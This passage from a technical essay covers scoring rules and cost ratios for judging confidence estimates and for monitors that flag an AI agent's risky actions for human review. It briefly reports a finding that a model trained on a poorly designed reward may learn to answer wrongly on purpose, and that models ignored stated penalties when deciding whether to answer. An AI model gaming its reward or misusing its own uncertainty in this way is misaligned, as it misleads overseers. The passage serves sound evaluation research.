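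AURC correctly penalizes the 300 extra errors in Ding and colleagues' example, rising from 0.438 to 0.605. It is still used for language models, as in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026).

AURC depends heavily on a few confident mistakes. Suppose a system gives five answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer is the least confident, the selective risk is 0 until the system accepts the last answer, when it becomes 1/5, and the AURC is 0.04. If the wrong answer is the most confident, the selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the AURC is 0.46, more than eleven times as high.

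Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this excessive in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. In one of their image tests, AURC favored the system that was less accurate and ranked its errors worse, because the other system had made a few very confident mistakes. Many of the images with such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of answers instead of the number accepted. In the example with five answers, it gives 0.04 and 0.20. Switching to this measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

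Like AUROC, both measures use only the order of the answers, so they ignore calibration. Traub and colleagues argue that including calibration dilutes the focus on ranking. This makes sense for a team that will set its threshold later using labeled data, but less sense for one that decides whether to let an action run based on a reported "1% chance of failure".

### Averaging over rejection costs

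Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, propose a score that doesn't require a single rejection cost but does reward calibration. The name stands for the expected cost of an uncertainty-augmented system, meaning one that reports both an answer and how uncertain it is. Let *u* be the system's stated chance that its answer is wrong, and let *error* be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The derivation has four steps:

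1. Accepting the answer costs *error*, and rejecting it costs γ.
2. Nobody knows the error in advance, but its expected value is *u* if the system is calibrated. The best decision, which statisticians call the Bayes decision, is therefore to accept the answer when *u* ≤ γ.
3. Once the error is known, the cost of that decision is γ for every rejection cost below *u*, and *error* for every rejection cost from *u* upward.
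4. To combine all rejection costs from 0 to 1, multiply the cost at each γ by a weight of (*n* + 1)γⁿ⁻¹ and integrate.

The number *n* controls which rejection costs count most. For *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, the results are:

ECUAS₀ = *u* − *error* × ln *u*

ECUAS₁ = *u*² + 2(1 − *u*) × *error*

These formulas assume that there are many possible answers, so that even the best guess could be almost certainly wrong. Lower scores are better:

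| Stated uncertainty *u* | Right answer, *n* = 0 | Wrong answer, *n* = 0 | Right answer, *n* = 1 | Wrong answer, *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.0001 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With *n* = 0, the penalty for a wrong answer is almost four times as large when the system was 99% sure as when it was 50% sure. With *n* = 1, it is 1.6 times as large.

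Both are proper scoring rules. If an answer's true chance of being wrong is *p*, the expected score for *n* = 0 is *u* − *p* ln *u*, which is lowest when *u* = *p*. This minimum is *p*(1 − ln *p*), which falls as *p* falls. A system therefore gets the best expected score by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its uncertainty honestly.

Some other ways of combining accuracy and uncertainty lack this property. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained on accuracy and log loss together may learn to give wrong answers. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its log loss is subtracted in both cases. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.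 They use the Brier score instead of log loss, and 1 minus their reward equals ECUAS₁. Training a small model this way cut its average calibration error on one set of questions from 0.37 to 0.03, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training (62.1% against 63.0%).

ECUAS₁ equals the error rate plus the Brier score of the stated uncertainties. In *BAS*, published a month before ECUAS, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) introduced a score that equals 1 − ECUAS₀. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining to answer, and averages over different penalties for a wrong answer.

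The measure of uncertainty has to match the cost it is meant to predict. Estienne and colleagues show that entropy, a common measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities, is the right measure when the cost is log loss but not when it is the number of errors. A language model's uncertainty should also refer to the meaning of its answer rather than the exact words. Similarly, if an agent could delete the same folder with any of three commands, the relevant chance of failure is the chance that it deletes the folder, however it divides its probability among the commands.

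### What *n* assumes about costs

The value of *n* determines how much weight each cost ratio gets. A mistake costs 1 and a review costs γ, so a mistake costs 1/γ times as much as a review. With *n* = 1, every γ gets the same weight, so 90% of the weight goes to cases where a mistake costs at most 10 times as much as a review. With *n* = 0, as with log loss, mistakes that cost 1 to 10 times as much as a review get the same total weight as those that cost 10 to 100 times as much. With *n* = 128, the largest value that Estienne and colleagues tested, over 90% of the weight goes to values of γ above 0.98. Reviews then cost almost as much as mistakes, and the score is close to the plain error rate.

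Estienne and colleagues recommend *n* = 0 when confident mistakes could have severe consequences. A team that knows its own rejection cost can put all the weight on that value, and the score then reduces to Chow's cost.

Like log loss, ECUAS₀ becomes infinite if a single wrong answer has a stated uncertainty of zero. Wu and colleagues avoid this by capping confidence at 99.99%, which limits the penalty for a wrong answer to 9.2. A 99% cap would reduce it to 4.6. Evaluators therefore need to report the cap along with *n*, especially for language models that often output 100% confidence.

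### Results for classifiers and language models

Estienne and colleagues first compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. VGG19 is about 100 times as large as ResNet-20 and makes fewer mistakes, but it is overconfident. In the table, every score except AURC is relative to a system that ignores the picture and always reports how common each category is:

| | ResNet-20 | VGG19 |
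|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.082 | 0.068 |
| AURC | 0.0092 | 0.0075 |
| ECUAS₁ | 0.141 | 0.127 |
| ECUAS₀ | 0.237 | 0.312 |
| ECUAS₀ after calibration | 0.190 | 0.180 |

VGG19 is better with *n* = 1 and worse with *n* = 0. Calibrating its probabilities puts it ahead for both values of *n* but slightly worsens its AURC, which rises to 0.0081. A developer who looked only at AURC would have no reason to calibrate the model.

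The researchers then tested language models on trivia questions. They found that automatic grading was often wrong, so they used 455 questions with carefully checked answers. On 256 of these, every system's answer matched the reference, and the researchers graded the answers to the other 199 by hand. They obtained each model's confidence in three ways: from the probability of the words in its answer, by asking it whether the answer was true, and by asking it to state a probability. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, were:

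| Source of confidence | Error rate | AURC | ECUAS₀ | ECUAS₁ | ECUAS₁₂₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.119 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 | 0.120 |
| Asking whether it is true | 0.119 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 | 0.132 |
| Stated probability | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 | 0.109 |

AURC is nearly the same for word probabilities and stated probabilities, while ECUAS₀ is 70% higher for stated probabilities. With *n* = 128, stated probabilities score better because the model made slightly fewer errors when it had to state a probability.

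About a dozen wrong answers given with high confidence could account for the large gap in ECUAS₀. The difference of 0.19 per question adds up to about 86 over the whole test, and one wrong answer with a stated uncertainty of 0.1% receives a penalty of 6.9.

This also makes ECUAS₀ very sensitive to grading errors, because marking a confident right answer as wrong adds a large penalty. When a language model graded the answers that didn't match the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.329 with word probabilities and 0.465 with stated probabilities. With human grading, the scores were 0.278 and 0.185, which reversed the ranking of the two methods.

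Wu and colleagues found similar differences on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had nearly equal AURCs (0.75 and 0.74) and nearly equal average calibration errors. But their scores, converted to ECUAS₀, were 3.97 and 2.26, because Llama gave more wrong answers with near-total confidence. Calibration lowered Llama's score to 0.98, which is only slightly better than the score of 1 for a system that never answers.

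### Replacing errors with harm

None of these experiments weights mistakes by severity. The derivation allows it, though, because the cost of accepting a wrong answer can be any amount of harm *h* instead of 1. The uncertainty *u* then becomes the expected harm of the action, and the rule is to let the action run if its expected harm is no greater than the cost of a review. If *M* is the largest expected harm possible, the score for *n* = 0 is

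ECUAS₀ = (*u* + *h* × ln(*M*/*u*)) / *M*

The harm has to be the full damage, because Chow's cost includes the cost of every review, even those that catch a failure. Adding the 1-unit review cost back to the net harms of 1, 10 and 100 gives full damages of 2, 11 and 101.

Take the earlier action with a 4% chance of a minor failure and a 1% chance of an irreversible one, which an agent should flag. Its expected harm is 0.04 × 2 + 0.01 × 101 = 1.09. The plain and severity-weighted scores for letting it run are:

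| What happens | Plain score, *u* = 0.05 | Weighted score, *u* = 1.09 | Weighted score, *u* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Minor failure | 3.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Irreversible failure | 3.05 | 4.54 | 6.23 |

The plain score is the same for both kinds of failure. The weighted score is about 45 times as high for the irreversible failure, and it would be higher still if the agent had reported an expected harm of only 0.2.

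The same method can rank detectors A and B. Suppose each reports the average harm of the actions it flags and of those it passes. For A these are 1.59 and 0.074 units, and for B they are 1.42 and 0.016. Relative to a detector that reports the overall average of 0.175 for every action, the scores are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost when a review costs 1 unit | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| ECUAS₀ | 0.86 | 0.77 |
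| ECUAS₁ | 0.996 | 0.994 |

B scores better on all three, but with *n* = 1 both detectors look almost useless. The largest possible harm is now 101 units, so ECUAS₁ gives 90% of its weight to reviews that cost more than 10 units each. At those costs, neither detector's flags are worth reviewing. A more harmful kind of failure would raise *M* and shift even more weight to high-cost reviews, so the default range of rejection costs is a poor choice when harms vary widely.

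Estienne and colleagues say that choosing the harm values is outside the scope of their paper. Their score can average over the cost of a review, but an evaluator still has to supply the severity weights.

### When nobody follows the rule

ECUAS assumes that someone will decide whether to request a review by comparing the stated uncertainty with the cost of the review. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit users who tune their threshold on labeled data and don't need uncertainties interpretable as probabilities. For them, Chow's cost at the tuned threshold is enough.

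An agent that decides when to ask for help may not follow the rule either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. They told the models the penalty. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-5-mini did respond to a stated cost ratio in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, so the result may depend on the task.

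Wang and colleagues then had software apply the rule to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The model's confidence contained useful information that it had not used in its own decisions, although declining every question would still have scored higher. ECUAS would measure only how useful that confidence is to someone who applies the rule. If the agent makes the decision, an evaluator also needs to calculate Chow's cost from the agent's actual choices.

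## How should cost ratios be chosen and reported?

Evaluators can set cost ratios and severity weights by asking people directly, convening a panel of experts, adding up monetary costs or relying on engineering judgement. These methods can give very different numbers for the same failure, partly because they include harm to different people.

### Asking for an exchange rate

The most direct method is to ask how many needless reviews someone would accept to stop one failure. Vickers and colleagues describe how a doctor might do this for prostate biopsies. The doctor and patient would probably both reject a biopsy at a 1% risk of cancer and agree to one at 99%. The doctor then raises the low figure and lowers the high one until the choice is no longer clear. The urologist in the earlier example would do at most 10 biopsies to find one cancer. Nine would be needless, so this urologist considers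 a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

The ratio is nine rather than ten because one of the ten biopsies finds the cancer. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. "At most two pauses to catch one misfiled document" gives a cost ratio of 1, while "at most two needless pauses per document caught" gives a ratio of 2. This difference of one hardly matters at a ratio of 100.

Asking the question separately for each level of severity also gives the severity weights. The weights in the running example correspond to answers of 1, 10 and 100 needless reviews. Someone who gave those answers should also accept up to ten serious failures to prevent one irreversible failure. If they would accept thirty, at least one of the answers needs to change.

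Tsalatsanis and colleagues ask about regret instead. A doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment and how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. The cost ratio is the first rating divided by the second. The paper's two hypothetical doctors give first ratings of 50 and 70, so if both gave a second rating of 10, their ratios would be 5 and 7. The scale poorly suits rare disasters because it stops at 100. Someone who rates a needless pause at 5 can't express a ratio above 20, however bad the failure is.

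### Panels, money and engineering judgement

Expert bodies can disagree too. Flores and colleagues discuss three risk thresholds for offering tamoxifen, each of which implies a different cost ratio. The historical standard of 1.66% implies that a missed cancer is 59 times as bad as a needless prescription. The ratio is 49 at a threshold of 2% and 32 at 3%, the threshold the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends.

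Measuring costs in money gives more precise numbers, but it can leave out most of the harm. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that screen posts and videos for content such as hate, violence and self-harm. A second model predicts when the first is wrong and sends those cases to a person. The paper prices a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate, and an error at the income the business would lose when customers left because of undetected errors. The price of an error therefore includes nothing for the people who see the harmful post. With these prices, a review cost about 64% as much as an error, so escalating a case was worthwhile only if the first model was more likely wrong than right.

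*Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals*, a study of a blood test for suspected prostate cancer, treats the ratio of harm between a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as the decision-maker's belief. It shows results over a range of ratios because that belief is uncertain. It reports the cost per net cancer detected separately, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a cancer.

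Engineers often judge whether an error rate is acceptable without stating a cost ratio. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. In simulated fog of medium severity, one monitor's rejections of good images made up 59% of the total. The researchers consider high rejection rates acceptable in such conditions because the conditions are rare. They may be right, but without a stated ratio, a pilot or an airline that disagreed couldn't tell how much their views differed.

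Money is most useful for pricing a false alarm, which mainly takes up a reviewer's time. The harm from a miss is harder to price, so it works better to ask how many needless reviews people would accept to avoid one miss.

### Who bears the harm, and who sets the ratio?

In medicine, the patient can often choose the cost ratio. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* compares a model for deciding on prostate biopsies with a simpler rule. At a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies without missing any more significant cancers than the rule did. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more cancers. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% therefore avoids 21 more biopsies, six of which would have found a cancer. A patient who prefers 30% accepts one missed cancer for every 2.5 needless biopsies avoided. The study suggests considering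 the higher threshold for patients who particularly want to avoid a biopsy or have a limited life expectancy.

Flores and colleagues point out that patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad it is to live with the side effects of treatment. Similarly, an agent's customers could agree that losing a database is a disaster but differ in how much they mind interruptions. Software could use a different threshold for each customer, as a doctor does for each patient. But a published comparison of detectors has to use some cost ratio, and the company that publishes the comparison may bear little of the harm from a missed failure.

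Suppose the company thinks an irreversible failure is as bad as 20 false alarms, and its customers think it is as bad as 400. With the other weights unchanged, detector B beats detector A only above 86, so the two sides would choose different detectors. Averaging doesn't resolve this, because the answer depends on what the evaluator averages:

- The ordinary average of the two ratios is 210, which favors B.
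- Their geometric mean is 89, which barely favors B.
- The average of the two threshold probabilities is 2.5%, which corresponds to a ratio of 39 and favors A.

If the company had said 100 instead of 20, both sides would have preferred B and needed no compromise, so it is worth checking whether a disagreement changes the ranking before trying to settle it. If it does, the evaluator can ask each group about the cost it knows best: reviewers and their employer about interruptions, and customers about losing their records. If the groups still disagree, the evaluator can publish the result under each ratio and name who supplied each ratio. Someone with authority over the agent still has to choose, but others can then see whose ratio that person used.

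### How NOHARM weighted medical harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem when they graded medical advice from language models. Their NOHARM benchmark has 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Each case comes with a list of possible actions, 4,249 in all, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model can do harm by recommending a bad action or by leaving out a necessary one.

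Three physicians independently rated every action on a nine-point scale that reflects both whether the action is appropriate and how much harm a mistake would do. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that omitting the action would cause mild, moderate or severe harm. Low ratings grade the harm of inappropriate actions, and middle ratings are for uncertain ones. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient, not financial costs.

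An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If two chose 9 and one chose 8, it counts as moderate. The researchers report 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action as agreement, even though they represent different levels of severity. The figure is therefore better evidence of agreement on what to do than on how bad a mistake would be.

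The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 31 models. Each made between 12 and 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, and about 77% of severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing in every case would have produced 29 severe errors, fewer than the worst models made. But every model made severe errors in a smaller share of cases than recommending nothing would have.

Those counts don't use severity weights, but the safety score does. In the first version, the score added up the weights of a model's errors in each case and capped the total at the weight of one severe error, so a second severe error in the same case had no effect. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than ten internal medicine physicians did on 30 of the cases, and the size of that lead depends on the weights.

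The physicians graded harms as mild, moderate or severe, but they didn't choose how much each level should count. The researchers tried a grid of whole-number weights and looked for a region where the ranking of models was stable. In the first version, they compared the top five models at each setting with the top five at neighboring settings, and chose weights of 1, 5 and 25. In a 2026 revision, they compared complete rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They chose 1, 8 and 24, the lowest weights at which tau reached 0.95.

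One severe error thus went from counting as much as five moderate errors to counting as much as three. The procedure could change the weights this way without anyone revising their judgment of how bad moderate harm is for a patient.

### What a stable ranking can justify

A ranking of detectors is useful only if it holds under small changes to the weights, since nobody can defend a weight of 24 over one of 23. But a ranking can be stable even when the weights are wrong.

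The running example shows how. Let a false alarm cost 1, a minor failure 1, a serious failure *s* and an irreversible failure *i*. A misses one more serious failure and six more irreversible ones than B, while B misses 37 more minor failures and raises 490 more false alarms. B therefore has the lower cost when

*s* + 6*i* > 37 + 490 = 527

With weights of 1:10:100, the left side is 610, so B wins. Changing each of the last two weights by at most 1 changes the left side by at most 7, so B also wins at every neighboring setting. With weights of 1:3:9, the left side is 57, and A wins there and at every neighboring setting. A grid search would find both rankings stable, although they are opposites. Choosing the lowest stable weights would make A the winner without anyone having considered how bad an irreversible failure is.

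Raising a weight from 2 to 3 increases it by half, while raising it from 8 to 9 increases it by an eighth, so rankings will tend to look more stable at higher weights, whatever the true harms are. With 31 models, even a tau of 0.95 means that up to 11 of the 465 model pairs could swap order between one setting and the next.

The case for a ranking is much stronger if the ranking stays the same under all the weights that people actually hold. To show this, the evaluator has to ask people for their weights first and then test the whole range of answers, rather than one step on either side of a chosen point.

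### The scale decides between A and B

The table shows total costs over the 10,000 actions under five severity scales, with a false alarm costing as much as a minor failure. The scales include both of NOHARM's, although those were meant for medical harm.

| Minor : serious : irreversible | A | B | Flag none | Lowest cost | B beats A if a false alarm costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 : 4 | 534 | 1,035 | 270 | Flag none | never |
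| 1 : 3 : 9 | 570 | 1,040 | 360 | Flag none | 0.041 |
| 1 : 5 : 25 (NOHARM, 2025) | 678 | 1,050 | 600 | Flag none | 0.24 |
| 1 : 8 : 24 (NOHARM, 2026) | 690 | 1,065 | 710 | A | 0.23 |
| 1 : 10 : 100 | 1,158 | 1,075 | 1,550 | B | 1.17 |

The last column is in units of minor harm. If a minor failure takes a minute to fix, B beats A on the 1:10:100 scale as long as reviewing a false alarm takes less than 70 seconds. On the 1:3:9 scale, the review would have to take less than two and a half seconds, which is barely enough time to read a command. On the 1:2:4 scale, A is better even if reviewing false alarms takes no time, because six irreversible failures count for less than the 37 extra minor failures that B misses.

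All five scales rank the three kinds of failure in the same order, so a panel that agreed only on the order could not choose between A, B and no detector. Even the two NOHARM scales lead to different decisions, though by small margins.

### Break-even ratios

An evaluator can also report the break-even ratio, the cost ratio at which two systems cost the same, so that readers can compare it with their own cost ratio. Liu (2026) did this in *The More the Better?* for language models that check credit memos against six requirements. The study used 300 synthetic memos with known defects to compare a single model checking all six requirements with three copies of the model checking two each.

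On three of the four models tested, the team of three caught more defects but also raised more false alarms. The team is cheaper when the cost ratio is above

break-even ratio = (increase in false-alarm rate / increase in recall) × (1 − π)/π

where π is the share of checks in which there is a defect. With Qwen3.5 27B, recall rose from 79.2% to 83.4% and the false-alarm rate from 4.7% to 7.6%, so the first factor is 0.029/0.042, or 0.69. The second depends on how common defects are:

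| Model | 37% defective, as in the test | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.3 | 15 | 38 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.2 | 13 | 34 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 11 | 22 |

On the test memos, the team is worthwhile for almost anyone who thinks a missed defect is worse than a false alarm. If only 1% of checks involve a defect, a miss has to be 22 to 77 times as bad as a false alarm for the team to be worthwhile. No cost ratio could justify using the team with the fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, because it caught slightly fewer defects than the single model and raised 15 false alarms where the single model raised none.

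The figures are imprecise. For Qwen3.5 27B at 2%, the 95% interval runs from 10 to 134, so a bank with a ratio of 50 couldn't be confident about either choice. Liu also notes that some of the team's false alarms quoted a sentence that was defective under a different requirement, so the team probably looks worse than it is.

A break-even ratio compares only two options, so it can also mislead when a third is better. Liu ran the single model three times on each memo, which took somewhat more computation than the team. At a defect rate of 2%, flagging whatever at least two of the three runs flagged had the lowest cost at low cost ratios, and flagging whatever any run flagged had the lowest cost at high ones. The team did not have the lowest cost for any model at any ratio tried, from 1 to 200, so comparing it only with a single run could have led someone to adopt it needlessly.

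Detectors A and B have a similar break-even point. On the 1:10:100 scale, with the same mix of severities, B has the lower cost at prevalence π as long as a false alarm costs less than 57.3 × π/(1 − π) minor failures. This limit is 1.17 at the example's prevalence of 2%, but only 0.057, about one-twentieth as much, at a prevalence of 0.1%.

### A range that is too narrow

Many papers instead recalculate their results at a few other ratios. This works only if the range includes the ratios readers might use. Bachar and colleagues varied the cost of a review from 0.4 to 0.9 of the cost of an error, which corresponds to net cost ratios from 1.5 down to 0.11. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a review costs about 0.02 of an error, a twentieth of the lowest value they tried. Their results therefore can't support conclusions about errors that cost far more than a review.

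The researchers write that changing the cost ratio doesn't affect how the methods rank. But their sensitivity table covers only their own method, so readers can't check this claim. They also kept the threshold they had chosen for a ratio of 0.64, although someone with a different ratio would choose a different threshold.

The table also seems to mix units. With fixed counts of errors and reviews, the cost must change linearly with the ratio, but for GPT-4o mini on text posts, the table lists 78 at a ratio of 0.4, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9. The 38 matches the dollar cost in the main results.

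The dollar costs look too low. Trusting the model on every post cost $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error, which puts a review at about $0.54. The 148 cases the method escalated would then cost about $80 to review, yet the reported total is $38. The likely reason is that the paper's formula charges for every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, so it counts the same saving twice. The method may still beat its rivals, but its savings over trusting the model are much smaller than the paper reports. Readers could redo the calculation at any cost ratio if they had the numbers of missed errors and needless reviews for each method.

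### Separate figures instead of one score

Liu recommends judging misses and false alarms separately, and Dario and colleagues do so with three figures. Each is a share of all the images in the test:

- Safety gain is the share that the runway software got wrong and the monitor rejected.
- Residual hazard is the share that the software got wrong and the monitor accepted.
- Availability cost is the share that the software got right and the monitor rejected.

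The first two always add up to the software's own error rate, which was 20.2% on 2,212 synthetic images. The researchers tested three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the software was designed for. Another checks whether image properties such as brightness resemble those of the training data. The third looks for unusual activity inside the network.

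| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Network activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Position and network activity | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| Reject every image | 0.202 | 0 | 0.798 |

The last row isn't in the study but follows from the error rate. All three figures are necessary. For example, the image monitor had a residual hazard of zero on images with mild random noise, but it achieved this by rejecting 99.8% of them.

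The figures don't include a cost ratio, but they are sufficient to apply one. Expected cost is the residual hazard times the net cost of a miss, plus the availability cost times the cost of a false alarm. The network monitor is better than none if a missed error is more than 1.65 times as bad as a needless rejection (0.066/0.040). Rejecting every image has a lower expected cost than using all three monitors if a missed error is more than about 4.6 times as bad. Misjudging where the runway is seems far more than 4.6 times as bad as handing the landing back to the pilot, so on these figures the pilot should land the plane. Dario and colleagues likewise conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. However, the test may be too harsh, because it scores each image separately and one bad image in a landing may do no harm.

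Three separate figures also suit readers who disagree about the cost ratio, such as an airline and a passenger, because a single score can't serve both. However, when one system has the lower hazard and another the lower availability cost, readers still have to weigh hazard against availability. If nobody publishes a ratio, each reader will do this privately, and a company can choose the system it prefers without saying what it gave up.

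Like recall and precision, the three figures count every error equally, whatever its severity, so A scores better than B on all three despite A's irreversible misses. The figures need to be split by severity, which the limit on irreversible misses discussed earlier already requires.

### A report on detectors A and B

A good report gives both the separate counts and one score, with the cost ratio next to it. Suppose a panel of reviewers and customers set the costs before anyone ran the test, by saying how many needless reviews they would accept to stop each kind of failure. In units of one needless review, the cost matrix is:

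| | Minor failure | Serious failure | Irreversible failure | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed | 2 | 11 | 101 | 0 |

Subtracting the cost of a correct flag gives the net costs of 1, 10 and 100. The results over 10,000 actions are:

| | A | B | Flag none | Flag all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failures missed, of 150 | 8 | 45 | 150 | 0 |
| Serious failures missed, of 40 | 6 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
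| Irreversible failures missed, of 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 9,800 harmless actions | 490 | 980 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Expected cost, total | 1,158 | 1,075 | 1,550 | 9,800 |
| Headline score: cost relative to flag none | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 6.32 |

The remaining entries tell readers when they should reach a different conclusion:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Prevalence in the test | 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 2.3% |
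| Break-even weight | B is cheaper than A if an irreversible failure is worse than 86 needless reviews |
| Break-even prevalence | B is cheaper than A if more than 1.7% of actions are failures |
| Best policy by cost of a false alarm, in minor failures | Flag all below 0.011, B up to 1.17, A up to 1.80, flag none above that |
| Best policy on other severity scales | Flag none at 1:2:4 and 1:3:9 |
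| Evidence on irreversible failures | Only ten cases, so B's true miss rate could be as high as 26% |

The break-even prevalence is at the lower end of the interval for the measured prevalence, so B's lead could come from a sample that happened to contain slightly too many failures. With the same costs and mix of severities, A would be the best choice at a prevalence of 1.5%, and using neither detector would have the lowest cost below about 1.1%.
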